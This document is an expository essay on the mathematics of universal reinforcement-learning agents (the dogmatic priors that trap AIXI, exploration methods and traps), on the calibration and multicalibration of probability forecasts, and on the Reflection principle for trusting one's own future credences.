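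Two corollaries extend the result. In the first, for any computable policy π and any ε above 0, there is a universal mixture such that every agent optimal under it earns within ε of what π earns, measured from the start, in any environment. This assumes finitely many possible actions and observations, bounded rewards and discount weights with a finite sum. The agent copies π until the remaining rewards are too small to matter. The second corollary covers agents with a finite lifetime. For any policy, computable or not, some universal mixture makes the policy's action the only optimal one at every step of the agent's life, provided the agent has followed the policy so far.

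Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the policy π gets every third bit right. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior gets the same fraction right, while flipping a coin would get half right on average. Leike and Hutter show that some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter scale if the scale uses a different mixture from the agent's.

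### A closed door

Suppose an agent is in a room where it receives a reward of 0.1 at every step. If it went through the room's door, it would receive 0.9 at every step. Let π be the policy of staying in the room, and let ε be 1/19. The agent then has credence 0.95 that hell lies behind the door.

| | Under ν (weight 0.95) | Under ξ (weight 0.05) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
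| Open the door | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.05 |

The agent stays, and gives up 0.8 per step for as long as it exists. A single positive reward on the other side of the door would refute ν. The cap of 0.05 already includes the value of finding this out, because it is calculated with the best possible rewards under ξ after the door opens. A more patient agent would also stay, because the punishment it fears lasts forever.

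The bias cuts the weight of every ordinary hypothesis by a factor of 20, which is like adding fewer than five bits to each program. For an agent that only predicts, the effect is small, raising the bound on total squared error by about 1.5. For the agent in the room, it makes the difference between 0.1 and 0.9, which is why AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen universal machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. But a dogmatic machine for a policy as simple as "stay put" could meet this requirement.

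A prior can have this effect without being contrived. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two levers. The first always pays 0.5. The second either pays 0 forever, which the agent gives a probability of 1/2, or pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent values reward at each step 0.9 times as much as reward at the step before. At the start, the second lever is worth trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its credence that the lever never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. This is less than the 0.5 from the first lever, so the agent never tries the second lever again, even if it starts paying at step 101.

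### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists call this pattern a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993. Each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs, which are right about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes. For example, a firm stays out of a market because it expects the incumbent to start a price war, but the incumbent would actually share the market. Because the firm never enters, it never learns that its belief is false. This is not a Nash equilibrium, which requires each strategy to be a best reply to the other players' actual strategies.

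As in Kalai and Lehrer's repeated games, a grain of truth in the agents' priors does not remove these false fears. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. They prove that if the priors contain a grain of truth, the agents converge on an approximate equilibrium in which each agent's policy is a best reply to its subjective beliefs.

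### Forced exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try actions that it doesn't expect to be worthwhile. In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the agent draws an environment at random, with probabilities given by its current credences, and follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of the discounted future. Then it draws again. Suppose the agent in the room gives the true environment a credence of 0.01. It will draw that environment about once in 100 draws on average. When it does, it will open the door and receive a reward that refutes ν.

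Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected shortfall of an agent using Thompson sampling tends to zero for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The shortfall is the gap between the best value attainable from the agent's current position and the value of its own policy. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it allows the agent to make bad mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become ever less probable.

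Other exploration methods have different guarantees. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes BayesExp as AIXI with bursts of exploration whenever the agent expects to learn more than a set amount. A later agent, Inq, explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. The most recent result uses plain random actions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves it for an agent that predicts its own future rewards without modelling the environment, and for a version of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour.

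| Method | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | expected shortfall tends to 0 | countable class contains the truth |
| BayesExp | average shortfall over time tends to 0, with probability 1 | planning horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | shortfall tends to 0, with probability 1 | geometric discounting, or similar |
| Constant random exploration | shortfall eventually stays within a chosen tolerance, with probability 1 | grain of truth about the agent's own future |

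Random actions work because every short sequence of actions always has some minimum probability. If an agent's forecasts are accurate for what it actually does, they must then also be accurate for actions it rarely takes, so it can't keep a false fear of those actions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, Kim and Lee's theorem requires random exploration on no more than one step in 10,000. Guarantees this strong require some randomness, because no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve a tolerance below 1/4 in every computable environment.

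Exploration can also remove the errors in self-confirming equilibria. If the firm explored, it would sooner or later test the market. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, constructs a class of policies and environments in which agents that use Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria, even in games they don't know in advance.

### Traps

All these guarantees measure how far the agent falls short of the best policy from its current position. An agent stuck in a pit with no way out has a shortfall of zero, because no policy would do better from there. Leike and colleagues call an agent asymptotically optimal if its shortfall goes to zero in the long run, and they acknowledge that such an agent must enter every trap in case one of them holds a large reward.

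A stricter measure is regret, the total reward lost compared with following the best policy from the start. Leike and colleagues show that regret per step tends to zero under Thompson sampling if the environment is recoverable and the discounting is well behaved. An environment is recoverable if, when an agent behaves badly for a while and then switches to the best policy, the reward it loses after the switch because of its earlier behavior tends to zero the later the switch happens. With geometric discounting, this is a very strong assumption, because the agent's planning horizon never grows and the environment must allow ever faster recovery.

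Cohen and colleagues consider what happens without recoverability, assuming that the true environment never offers the agent a prospect of near-maximal reward forever. They prove that if an agent's shortfall tends to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, then any given event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent has no further recognizable chance of bringing it about.

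The argument is that such an agent can never permanently give up on a plan. Suppose it has tried some plan n times and stops. One computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after attempt n + 1, and the agent must do well there too. So it keeps trying the plan whenever it gets the chance. If each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The agent can avoid destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many other abilities too. They conclude that it may be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

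Ruling out traps in advance helps. If a Bayesian agent considers only fully observable environments in which every state remains reachable, and its planning horizon grows without bound, its behaviour becomes optimal in the long run. But it then assigns zero credence to irreversible harm, which violates Cromwell's rule.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. The closed door poses the same problem, because the dogmatic agent would have the same evidence if hell really lay behind it, and would then be right to stay. A rule that forces every agent through the door would help an agent whose fear is false, but it would also send an agent into hell if its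 fear is true.

Outside help can let an agent discover that a fear is false. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers, provided that its priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Plaut and colleagues prove a related result for environments with infinitely many states, where the agent assumes that what is safe in one state is probably safe in similar ones. Its regret relative to the mentor and its requests for help both grow more slowly than time. The bound weakens quickly as states become more complex. If a state takes n numbers to describe, regret over T steps can grow like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), which is T^0.75 for n = 1 but about T^0.95 for n = 10. Neither guarantee helps if the mentor shares the fear, because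 an agent can match a mentor who never opens the door by staying in the room.

### Experiments

*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with accompanying software, includes a test of the dogmatic prior. The agent starts in the corner of a small maze and believes that the neighbouring squares are probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It loses 1 point per step by waiting. The maze contains no traps, but the agent stays in the corner for the whole run and never earns a positive reward. It plans by simulating possible futures, using a prior that the experimenter wrote by hand. The run confirms the theorem's logic in a computable setting, but it can't show whether training would give a neural network a similar fear.

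In the same kind of maze, but with an ordinary prior, Thompson sampling did worse than the approximation of AIXI at finding a square that dispensed rewards. It stuck to one guess about the location for 10 to 15 steps, although four steps on a square were enough to rule that square out with over 99% confidence. The thesis also reports a test of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of actions from experience. This agent took a random action on 5% of steps and began with high estimates for every action, but it rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. Cohen and colleagues report a better result for guided exploration. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents. None of these experiments gave a trained agent a false fear and then tested whether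 exploration removed it.

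## Calibrated forecasts that carry little knowledge

The agent in the closed room kept its false belief because the agent never tested it. A weather forecaster's predictions can be tested every day by comparing them with the actual weather. But calibration is a weak standard that even someone who knows almost nothing about the weather can meet.

### Two forecasters in alternating rain

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate calibration from expertise with an example in which it rains every second day. One forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day, while another announces 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are calibrated, because it rains on half of the days called 50%, all of the days called 100%, and none of the days called 0%.

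Their mean squared errors differ. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The first forecaster is off by 0.5 every day, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25, and the second is never off at all. Statisticians call this measure the Brier score, and it splits into two parts. Sort the days into bins, one for each forecast used. In a bin with forecast c, where it rained on a fraction r of the days, the mean squared error is

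(c − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first term, averaged over all days, is the calibration score. The second is the refinement score, which is low when the days in each bin had similar outcomes.

| Forecaster | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% on wet days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

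The third forecaster is poorly calibrated but knows the pattern. Anyone who keeps records can correct the forecasts by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration score, whatever the weather. The correction can't help the first forecaster, who gives the same forecast every day.

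Calibration still has some practical value. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and being without one in the rain is a loss of 0.9, so it is worth carrying one whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If it rains every other day, someone who listens to the first forecaster carries an umbrella every day, for an average loss of 0.05. Never carrying one would give an average loss of 0.45, so the listener is right to take "50%" at face value. Someone who listens to the second forecaster has an average loss of 0.

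### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

Dawid's theorem applies to a forecaster who derives every forecast from a single prior and learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. A test set of days can be chosen by any rule that decides whether to include each day using only what the forecaster knew the day before, such as a rule that selects odd days or days with a forecast near 30%. The theorem shows that the forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the test set is infinite, the gap between the average forecast and the proportion of wet days in it tends to zero.

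The proof has three steps.

1. Each day's error is the outcome minus the forecast. The forecaster expects it to be zero on average, because the forecast is the forecaster's own expected value for the outcome. Its variance is at most 1/4.
2. Divide the error on the nth day of the test set by n, and add up the results. The variance of the sum never exceeds (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A sum whose next term always has expected value zero, and whose variance stays bounded, converges with probability 1.
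3. By a standard lemma, the average error must then tend to zero.

Every probability in the proof is the forecaster's own, so nothing follows about the actual weather.

Dawid describes a forecaster who each day names a temperature that he gives the next day's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding. Suppose the maximum exceeds it on 80 of the first 100 days. Under the forecaster's prior, these events were like tosses of a fair coin, so the probability of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. Correcting the next figure upwards would be incoherent, however obvious the correction seems, because that figure already takes the record into account in the way the prior prescribes. Dawid thought that people should make such corrections anyway, treating their own priors as tentatively as they would treat a statistical model, though he admitted that this might not work better.

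In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane objected that nobody has the prior that the theorem assumes, since it would have to cover all future data and discoveries. He added that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the infinite limit. A person without a complete prior can recalibrate without contradicting any earlier commitment. This doesn't help an idealized agent such as AIXI, which has a complete prior.

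The theorem also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that a coherent person who knows all earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated, but without this feedback, a further condition is needed to guarantee that expectation. For example, suppose someone gives credence 0.5 to each of a hundred claims and is sure they are either all true or all false. That person is coherent and certain of being miscalibrated.

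### Weather that defeats any fixed method

Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent prior would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none would. He imagined weather that depends on the forecast. After a forecast x of 1/2 or less, it rains with probability x + 1/2, and after a higher forecast it rains with probability 1 − x. The frequency of rain therefore never matches the forecast. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%.

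Dawid replied with a different proof. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) sets out the simplest version. The weather follows the recipe from Putnam's argument against Carnap, so it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and in that group the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by at least 0.5.

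Laplace's rule, for example, gives rain forecasts of 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on when dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry day. Since the forecasts approach 50% and half the days are wet, they pass a rough check that groups similar forecasts together in the long run. They fail a check that separates forecasts below 50% from the rest, because it rains after every forecast below 50% and never after the others.

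How much this matters depends on how common such sequences are. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, recounts that Mark Schervish found uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails. Dawid answered that these sequences must be sparse in some sense, since any computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot proved that they are typical in Freedman's topological sense. After any finite stretch of weather, an adversary can choose a next stretch that spoils the forecaster's record again, and can do this infinitely often. Belot concludes that Bayesians must be certain of succeeding at a task where failure is typical. Dawid's sense of rarity, like Doob's, depends on the prior. Belot's result would be worrying mainly if something were steering the weather against the forecaster.

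### Passing tests without knowledge

The adversary needs to know the forecast before choosing the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can defeat this adversary by randomizing. Each day, the forecaster assigns probabilities to several possible forecasts and draws one. The weather may depend on the forecaster's method and on everything that has already happened, but not on the current draw. The forecaster can then bring the calibration score as close to zero as desired without knowing anything about the process that generates the weather.

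One way to do this uses only the forecaster's records. Suppose it has rained on more than 50% of the days with a forecast of 50%, and on less than 51% of the days with a forecast of 51%. Rain would worsen the record for 50% and improve the record for 51%, and a dry day would do the opposite. The forecaster picks between the two forecasts at random, with odds that make these effects nearly cancel, so the errors grow slowly whatever the weather. A suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists, unless some forecast already has a perfect record. It can't rain on fewer than 0% of the days called 0% or on more than 100% of the days called 100%, so somewhere in between the records switch from too much rain to too little.

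Foster and Vohra (2011) give a more general argument in *Calibration*, which treats forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, even a randomized one, they could score near zero by announcing the true chance of rain to the nearest percentage point. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a single randomized forecasting strategy does about as well against every strategy Nature could use. The result has a small limit, because V'yugin proves that if the forecasts stay on a fixed grid, an adversary can keep the error at or above a quarter of the grid's spacing, which is 0.25 percentage points for forecasts in whole percentages.

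Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the argument far beyond calibration. Suppose an inspector looks at a record of forecasts and outcomes and either passes or fails the forecaster. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The inspector decides after a finite number of days.
- Someone who announces the true probabilities will very likely pass, whatever the true process is.
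- The forecaster knows the test and may randomize.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the process can therefore pass with the same high probability on every sequence of outcomes. This follows from the minimax theorem because, for any process, forecasting the true probabilities would pass. Shmaya later proved a similar result for tests that examine the whole infinite record. It covers every Borel test, a class that includes practically any test someone could write down.

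An inspector can do better by dropping one of the assumptions. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra in which the outcomes may encode a number followed by its factors. To pass, a forecaster who doesn't know the process would have to factor large numbers, which probably can't be done quickly. The strategies that Sandroni's theorem guarantees may therefore take far too long to compute. An inspector can also compare two forecasters. If one knows the true probabilities, a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein can identify which one within a fixed time. If neither knows them, both may pass a test designed to detect knowledge.

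### Forecasts that make themselves true

In Oakes's example, the weather reacts so that no forecast comes true. When people react to a forecast, several different forecasts may each come true. Suppose an analyst publishes the chance that depositors will make a run on a bank, choosing a different bank each week. The depositors read the forecast, and their reaction determines the actual chance of a run:

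- After a forecast of 30% or less, it is 10%.
- After a forecast x between 30% and 70%, it is 2x − 50%.
- After a forecast of 70% or more, it is 90%.

If the analyst always says 10%, there are runs on 10% of the banks, and if the analyst always says 90%, there are runs on 90% of them. Both policies are perfectly calibrated, but the 90% forecast ruins most of the banks. A forecast of 50% also matches the frequency of runs that follows. At least one forecast must match if the frequency of runs varies continuously with the forecast. Oakes avoided this by having the frequency jump at a forecast of 1/2.

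Checking the record and correcting the forecast doesn't reliably lead to the harmless policy. An analyst who starts at 60% sees runs on 70% of the banks, raises the forecast to 70%, and then sees runs on 90%. Another starts at 40%, sees runs on 30%, lowers the forecast to 30%, and then sees runs on 10%. Like the agent that never opened the door, each analyst ends up with an excellent record but no evidence of what the other forecast would have caused.

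The Brier score doesn't distinguish the two policies either, since it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both. If high forecasts caused runs on 95% of banks instead, a forecast of 95% would score 0.0475. An employer who paid for a low Brier score would then reward the analyst who caused the panic.

### Scoring rules, subgroups and indistinguishability

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster announces the true probability. If the true chance is d, the expected squared error of a forecast c is (c − d)² + d(1 − d), which is smallest when c = d. The argument takes d as fixed, so it fails for the bank runs, where d depends on c.

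A proper scoring rule penalizes a forecaster who always says 50% only relative to a better one. A forecaster could get a Brier score of 0.25 by missing a simple pattern or by correctly giving 50% for each flip of a fair coin. Foster and Hart (2026) found in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts calibrated by the quadratic measure are calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, so nobody who acts on them could have gained in the long run by reading a given forecast as some other number. The choice of rule can still change which forecasts count as more refined. Of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one can do at least as well as the other by squared error and worse by another bounded proper rule, so which of them knows more may depend on what decisions the forecasts are for.

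Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection as well as overall. Suppose a hospital gives 1,000 patients a risk score of 0.3 for an adverse event, and 300 of them have it. The score is calibrated, but if 100 of the patients share a rare medical history and 60 of them have the event, the score is far too low for that group and slightly too high for the other 900 patients. Multicalibration rules out this error if patients with that history are one of the chosen groups. It also rules out the constant 50% forecast for rain that falls every other day, if odd days are a group.

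Multicalibration also guarantees useful knowledge if the collection of groups is rich enough. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) notes that users can turn a multicalibrated predictor into near-optimal decisions for a broad family of loss functions. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, considered a stricter standard, calibration on every test set that a computer program could select. He proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet this standard for the same outcomes must agree in the long run. If it rains every other day, such forecasts must approach 100% on wet days and 0% on dry ones. Schervish's sequences show that for some outcomes no computable forecaster can meet the standard.

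Outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares the real world with an imagined one that has the same patients, but where each patient's outcome is drawn at random with exactly the probability that the predictor stated. The predictor meets the condition if no test in a chosen family can distinguish real records from imagined ones. Gopalan and Hu explain that this is equivalent to multicalibration when the tests use group membership, the forecast and the outcome. Under either condition, then, a predictor that treats the outcomes as coin tosses will pass even if a hidden rule determines every outcome, as long as the tests can't detect that rule.

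| Forecast | Calibration | Comparison by Brier score | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day in alternating rain | passes | loses to the forecaster who names each day | fails if odd days are a group |
| 30% for all patients, including those at 60% | passes | loses to a forecaster who separates them | fails if those patients are a group |
| 90% for bank runs that the forecast causes | passes | ties with 10% | passes if all groups of banks react alike |
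| 99% for the invisible planet | no outcome to check | no outcome to check | no outcome to check |

### Multicalibration in trained predictors

Companies were slow to adopt multicalibration, partly because someone had to list the groups by hand. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta now uses in hundreds of models. Engineers specify only which features matter, such as age and country. An ensemble of decision trees takes these features and the model's prediction, looks for regions where predictions are too high or too low, and corrects those predictions. Correcting one region can make predictions worse in another, so the method repeats these steps until the error on held-out data stops falling.

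On 24 of 27 models in live trials, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which adjusts all predictions with a single fitted curve. In a larger set of more than 120 models, it improved the logarithmic score (another proper scoring rule) for 88.7% and ordinary calibration error for 86.0%. These gains matter because correcting for subgroups could easily have made the predictions worse overall.

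Platt scaling can be a weak baseline. One test in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) used a tree-based model and US census data on laptop computers. Platt scaling raised the multicalibration error from about 0.05 to about 0.4, while isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls, lowered it to about 0.03. Neither method uses information about groups, so a standard correction may help subgroups or harm them badly, and the only way to find out is to check the groups.

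Such checks require outcome data for every group, which can be expensive. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes how to measure and correct multicalibration error using only weak labels, which give indirect or incomplete information about outcomes. In a simulation, each halving of the measurement error took four times as much data. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), the rule practitioners use to decide when to stop correcting has little theoretical justification, even though the method's success depends on it. An outside auditor may have a harder task than the developer, because *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that estimating the multicalibration error of an existing predictor can take more computation than training a multicalibrated one.

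## Trust in one's own future opinions

Reflection concerns only how an agent's present opinion relates to the opinions the agent expects to hold later, so checking it doesn't require the record of outcomes needed to test a forecaster. An agent who satisfies Reflection treats its future self as an expert, whether or not that self will be one.

### Why conditionalizers satisfy Reflection

Suppose that exactly one of the propositions E₁, …, Eₙ is true. (Such a set is a partition, and its members are cells.) An agent is certain that it will learn which cell is true and conditionalize on it. Its later credence in A will then be P₀(A | Eᵢ) with probability P₀(Eᵢ), so its expected later credence is

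Σ P₀(Eᵢ) × P₀(A | Eᵢ) = Σ P₀(A and Eᵢ) = P₀(A).

The conditional form of Reflection follows in the same way. The agent's later credence in A equals x in exactly those cells where P₀(A | Eᵢ) = x. The agent's current credence in A, given that one of those cells is true, is an average of these values, so it also equals x.

For example, Ann gives probability 0.4 to her barometer falling, which would raise her credence in rain to 0.75, and 0.6 to it staying steady, which would lower her credence to 1/6. Her expected later credence is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.4, which is her current credence.

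The proof works for any prior, however foolish. Before two tosses of a coin, someone who uses Laplace's rule has credence 1/2 that the second will land heads, and expects to move to 2/3 if the first lands heads or 1/3 if it lands tails. A counter-inductivist also starts at 1/2, but expects to move to 1/3 after heads or 2/3 after tails. Each agent's expected future credence is 1/2, the same as its current credence, so both satisfy Reflection. A dogmatist can satisfy it just as easily. Satisfying Reflection gives an agent no grounds for trusting its future opinions, because the agent judges those opinions using the same prior that will produce them.

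Van Fraassen derived Reflection from conditionalization, and he thought it remarkable that nobody had raised the objections to Reflection against conditionalization as well. He did not think that rationality requires conditionalization, and he wanted a weaker condition for people who change their minds in other ways. Jonathan Weisberg found a gap in the derivation, which Briggs (2009) notes in *Distorted Reflection*. The derivation requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalize. An agent that will conditionalize but suspects that it won't can violate Reflection.

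### The betting argument

In 1984 van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book whose bets take place at two different times. The philosopher David Christensen's example of a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms shows how it works. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you will take the drug tonight. Your credence that you can fly is 0.01, and it would still be 0.01 on the supposition that you will feel sure of it tomorrow. A bookmaker offers you three bets:

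1. Today you sell him, for 1 cent, a ticket that pays a dollar if you can fly. The sale is void if you don't take the drug.
2. Today you also bet 49 cents at even odds that you will take the drug.
3. Tomorrow, if you have taken the drug, you buy the ticket back for 99 cents.

| | You take the drug | You don't |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the ticket | gains 1 cent | void |
| Bet on taking the drug | gains 49 cents | loses 49 cents |
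| Buying the ticket back | loses 99 cents | no trade |
| Total | loses 49 cents | loses 49 cents |

Each bet is fair by your credences when you make it. In general, suppose you give probability d to later having credence r in A, and your present credence in A, given that you will, is n. The bookmaker can then guarantee himself d times the difference between r and n. Here that is 0.5 × 0.98, or 49 cents on the dollar.

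By 1995 van Fraassen no longer relied on this argument, because he thought it rested on an oversimplified theory of decision. He instead based Reflection on a person's commitment to change their mind only in ways they can now endorse.

### The drug and the dinner

Reflection gives the wrong result in the drug example. If you were certain that you would take the drug, Reflection would require you to be 99% sure now that you can fly. A second counterexample, from William Talbott, involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti for dinner. A year from now you will have forgotten this meal and will remember only that you ate spaghetti about one night in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection therefore requires your credence to be 0.1 now, even though you can see that you are eating spaghetti.

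Van Fraassen replied that a year from now you should have a definite opinion about how often you ate spaghetti but no opinion about whether you ate it tonight. This satisfies his weaker principle, because a completely vague opinion leaves open every probability from 0 to 1. But it ignores relevant information, since someone who knows they ate spaghetti one night in ten has a good reason to assign a probability of about 0.1 to having eaten it on any particular night.

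He responded to the drug case with a dilemma. He imagined scientists who discover that a dietary deficiency causes materialism in philosophy, and who know that their own diet will be deficient for the next five years. If they can resist the effect, they should answer that, being forewarned, they will take care to change their minds only for good reasons. If they cannot, what they say later will be "a sad parody of epistemic activity", and Reflection will not apply to it, just as it does not apply to the opinions of the dead. This handles cases that clearly fall on one side or the other, but it is less help to someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of being deranged tomorrow and wants to know how much weight to give tomorrow's opinion.

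### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs explains how you can be open to a Dutch book in the drug case without having done anything wrong. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because the two cannot both be true, but someone who believes that they hold both beliefs is only self-doubting. It is possible to hold both, and they may have good evidence that they do.

In the similar test for bets, we take the bets that the agent's actual credences support and check how they would turn out in every possible world, including worlds where the agent's credences are different. Ann's two tickets in the first section lose 20 cents in every world, so they reveal incoherence. If you never take the drug, you make only the first two bets and lose 49 cents. In a world where you took the drug and couldn't fly, those two bets would have won you 50 cents. The bookmaker's profit in that world depends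 on a third bet that only your drugged self would accept. The Dutch book against violating Reflection therefore reveals self-doubt, while the similar one against violating conditionalization reveals incoherence. According to Briggs, someone who violates Reflection suspects that they will fail to conditionalize, and this suspicion may be perfectly reasonable.

Briggs replaces Reflection with two principles. Qualified Reflection requires present credence to match later credence only if the agent is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. Distorted Reflection covers everyone else:

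P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D.

D is how far the agent expects r to exceed the credence that its later evidence would support. In the drug case, D is 0.99 minus your present credence that you can fly, so learning that you will feel sure you can fly should not change your opinion. Patrick Maher's example of an eloquent magician falls between no trust and full trust. You are 90% sure that he knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will convince you completely whatever he says. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. D is therefore 0.05, and if you suppose that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads should be 0.95.

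A scientist at a small university believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs accepts the uncomfortable result that if the scientist expects to respond correctly to true and unmisleading evidence, she has to lower her confidence before the evidence arrives. This seems right, since other people's failures are already evidence about her own case.

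Distorted Reflection follows from the probability axioms, so every coherent agent satisfies it. Each agent also estimates the distortion term D for itself, so a counter-inductivist who is certain that he will conditionalize correctly sets D to zero and trusts his later opinions completely.

### Agents who do not know their own credences

The betting argument assumes that agents know what their credences are. Zollman and Dorst (2024) drop this assumption in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*. Their agent is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she will become certain of heads. If it lands tails, she will fail to register the result, and her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Her expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but her present credence is 0.5, so she violates Reflection.

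If the coin lands tails, she could work this out from still being unsure. Zollman and Dorst describe two agents who don't. The first is unstable. She had been certain that she would learn it if the coin landed heads. Now she knows that she is unsure, but she takes seriously the possibility that it landed heads without her learning it. The second doesn't know her own credences, so she can't tell that she is unsure.

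A bookmaker can exploit either agent if she posts her prices. He buys a ticket on heads for 50 cents before the toss. Afterwards, if her price for heads is a dollar, he keeps the ticket and collects a dollar. If her price is still 50 cents, he knows that the coin landed tails, so he sells her two worthless tickets on heads for 50 cents each. He makes 50 cents either way. If she posts no prices and only accepts or refuses his offers, he can do something similar by first making a small offer to find out what she believes.

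However, the second agent can learn from the same clues. When she sees herself post a price of 50 cents, she can infer that the coin landed tails. She then avoids the loss, but she also stops violating Reflection.

| Betting arrangement | Unstable agent | Agent who doesn't know her credences |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posts prices, bookmaker responds | sure loss | sure loss, unless she learns from her own prices |
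| Bookmaker makes offers and adapts them to her answers | sure loss | sure loss, unless she learns from her own answers |
| Bookmaker fixes every offer in advance | sure loss | no sure loss |

The argument is therefore strongest against people who know that they reliably act on their credences, since they can discover their credences by acting. People may not be this reliable. Someone whose credence is 0.4 might accept an even bet through a momentary error, so accepting it wouldn't tell them much about what they believe. But random errors also make it harder to define a Dutch book. A person with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails will sometimes refuse one of the bets, and then even this obvious incoherence doesn't guarantee a loss.

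The right-hand column is safe in the last row because the agent satisfies a weaker condition, which Kevin Dorst, Benjamin Levinstein and colleagues proposed in *Deference Done Better* (2021). As Zollman and Dorst explain it, an agent values her future credences if, for every decision she might face, she would be at least as happy to leave it to her future self as to make it now. The agent with the coin meets this condition because she will later either have the same credences as today or be certain of the truth, so waiting can't hurt her. She could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the coin and keeping a credence of 0.5 whatever happened, but she would lose useful information.

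If agents know their own credences, valuing one's future credences is equivalent to satisfying Reflection. Otherwise, the valuing condition allows reasonable people whom Reflection excludes, but it also allows everyone who satisfies Reflection, including the counter-inductivist.

### Certifying one's own reliability

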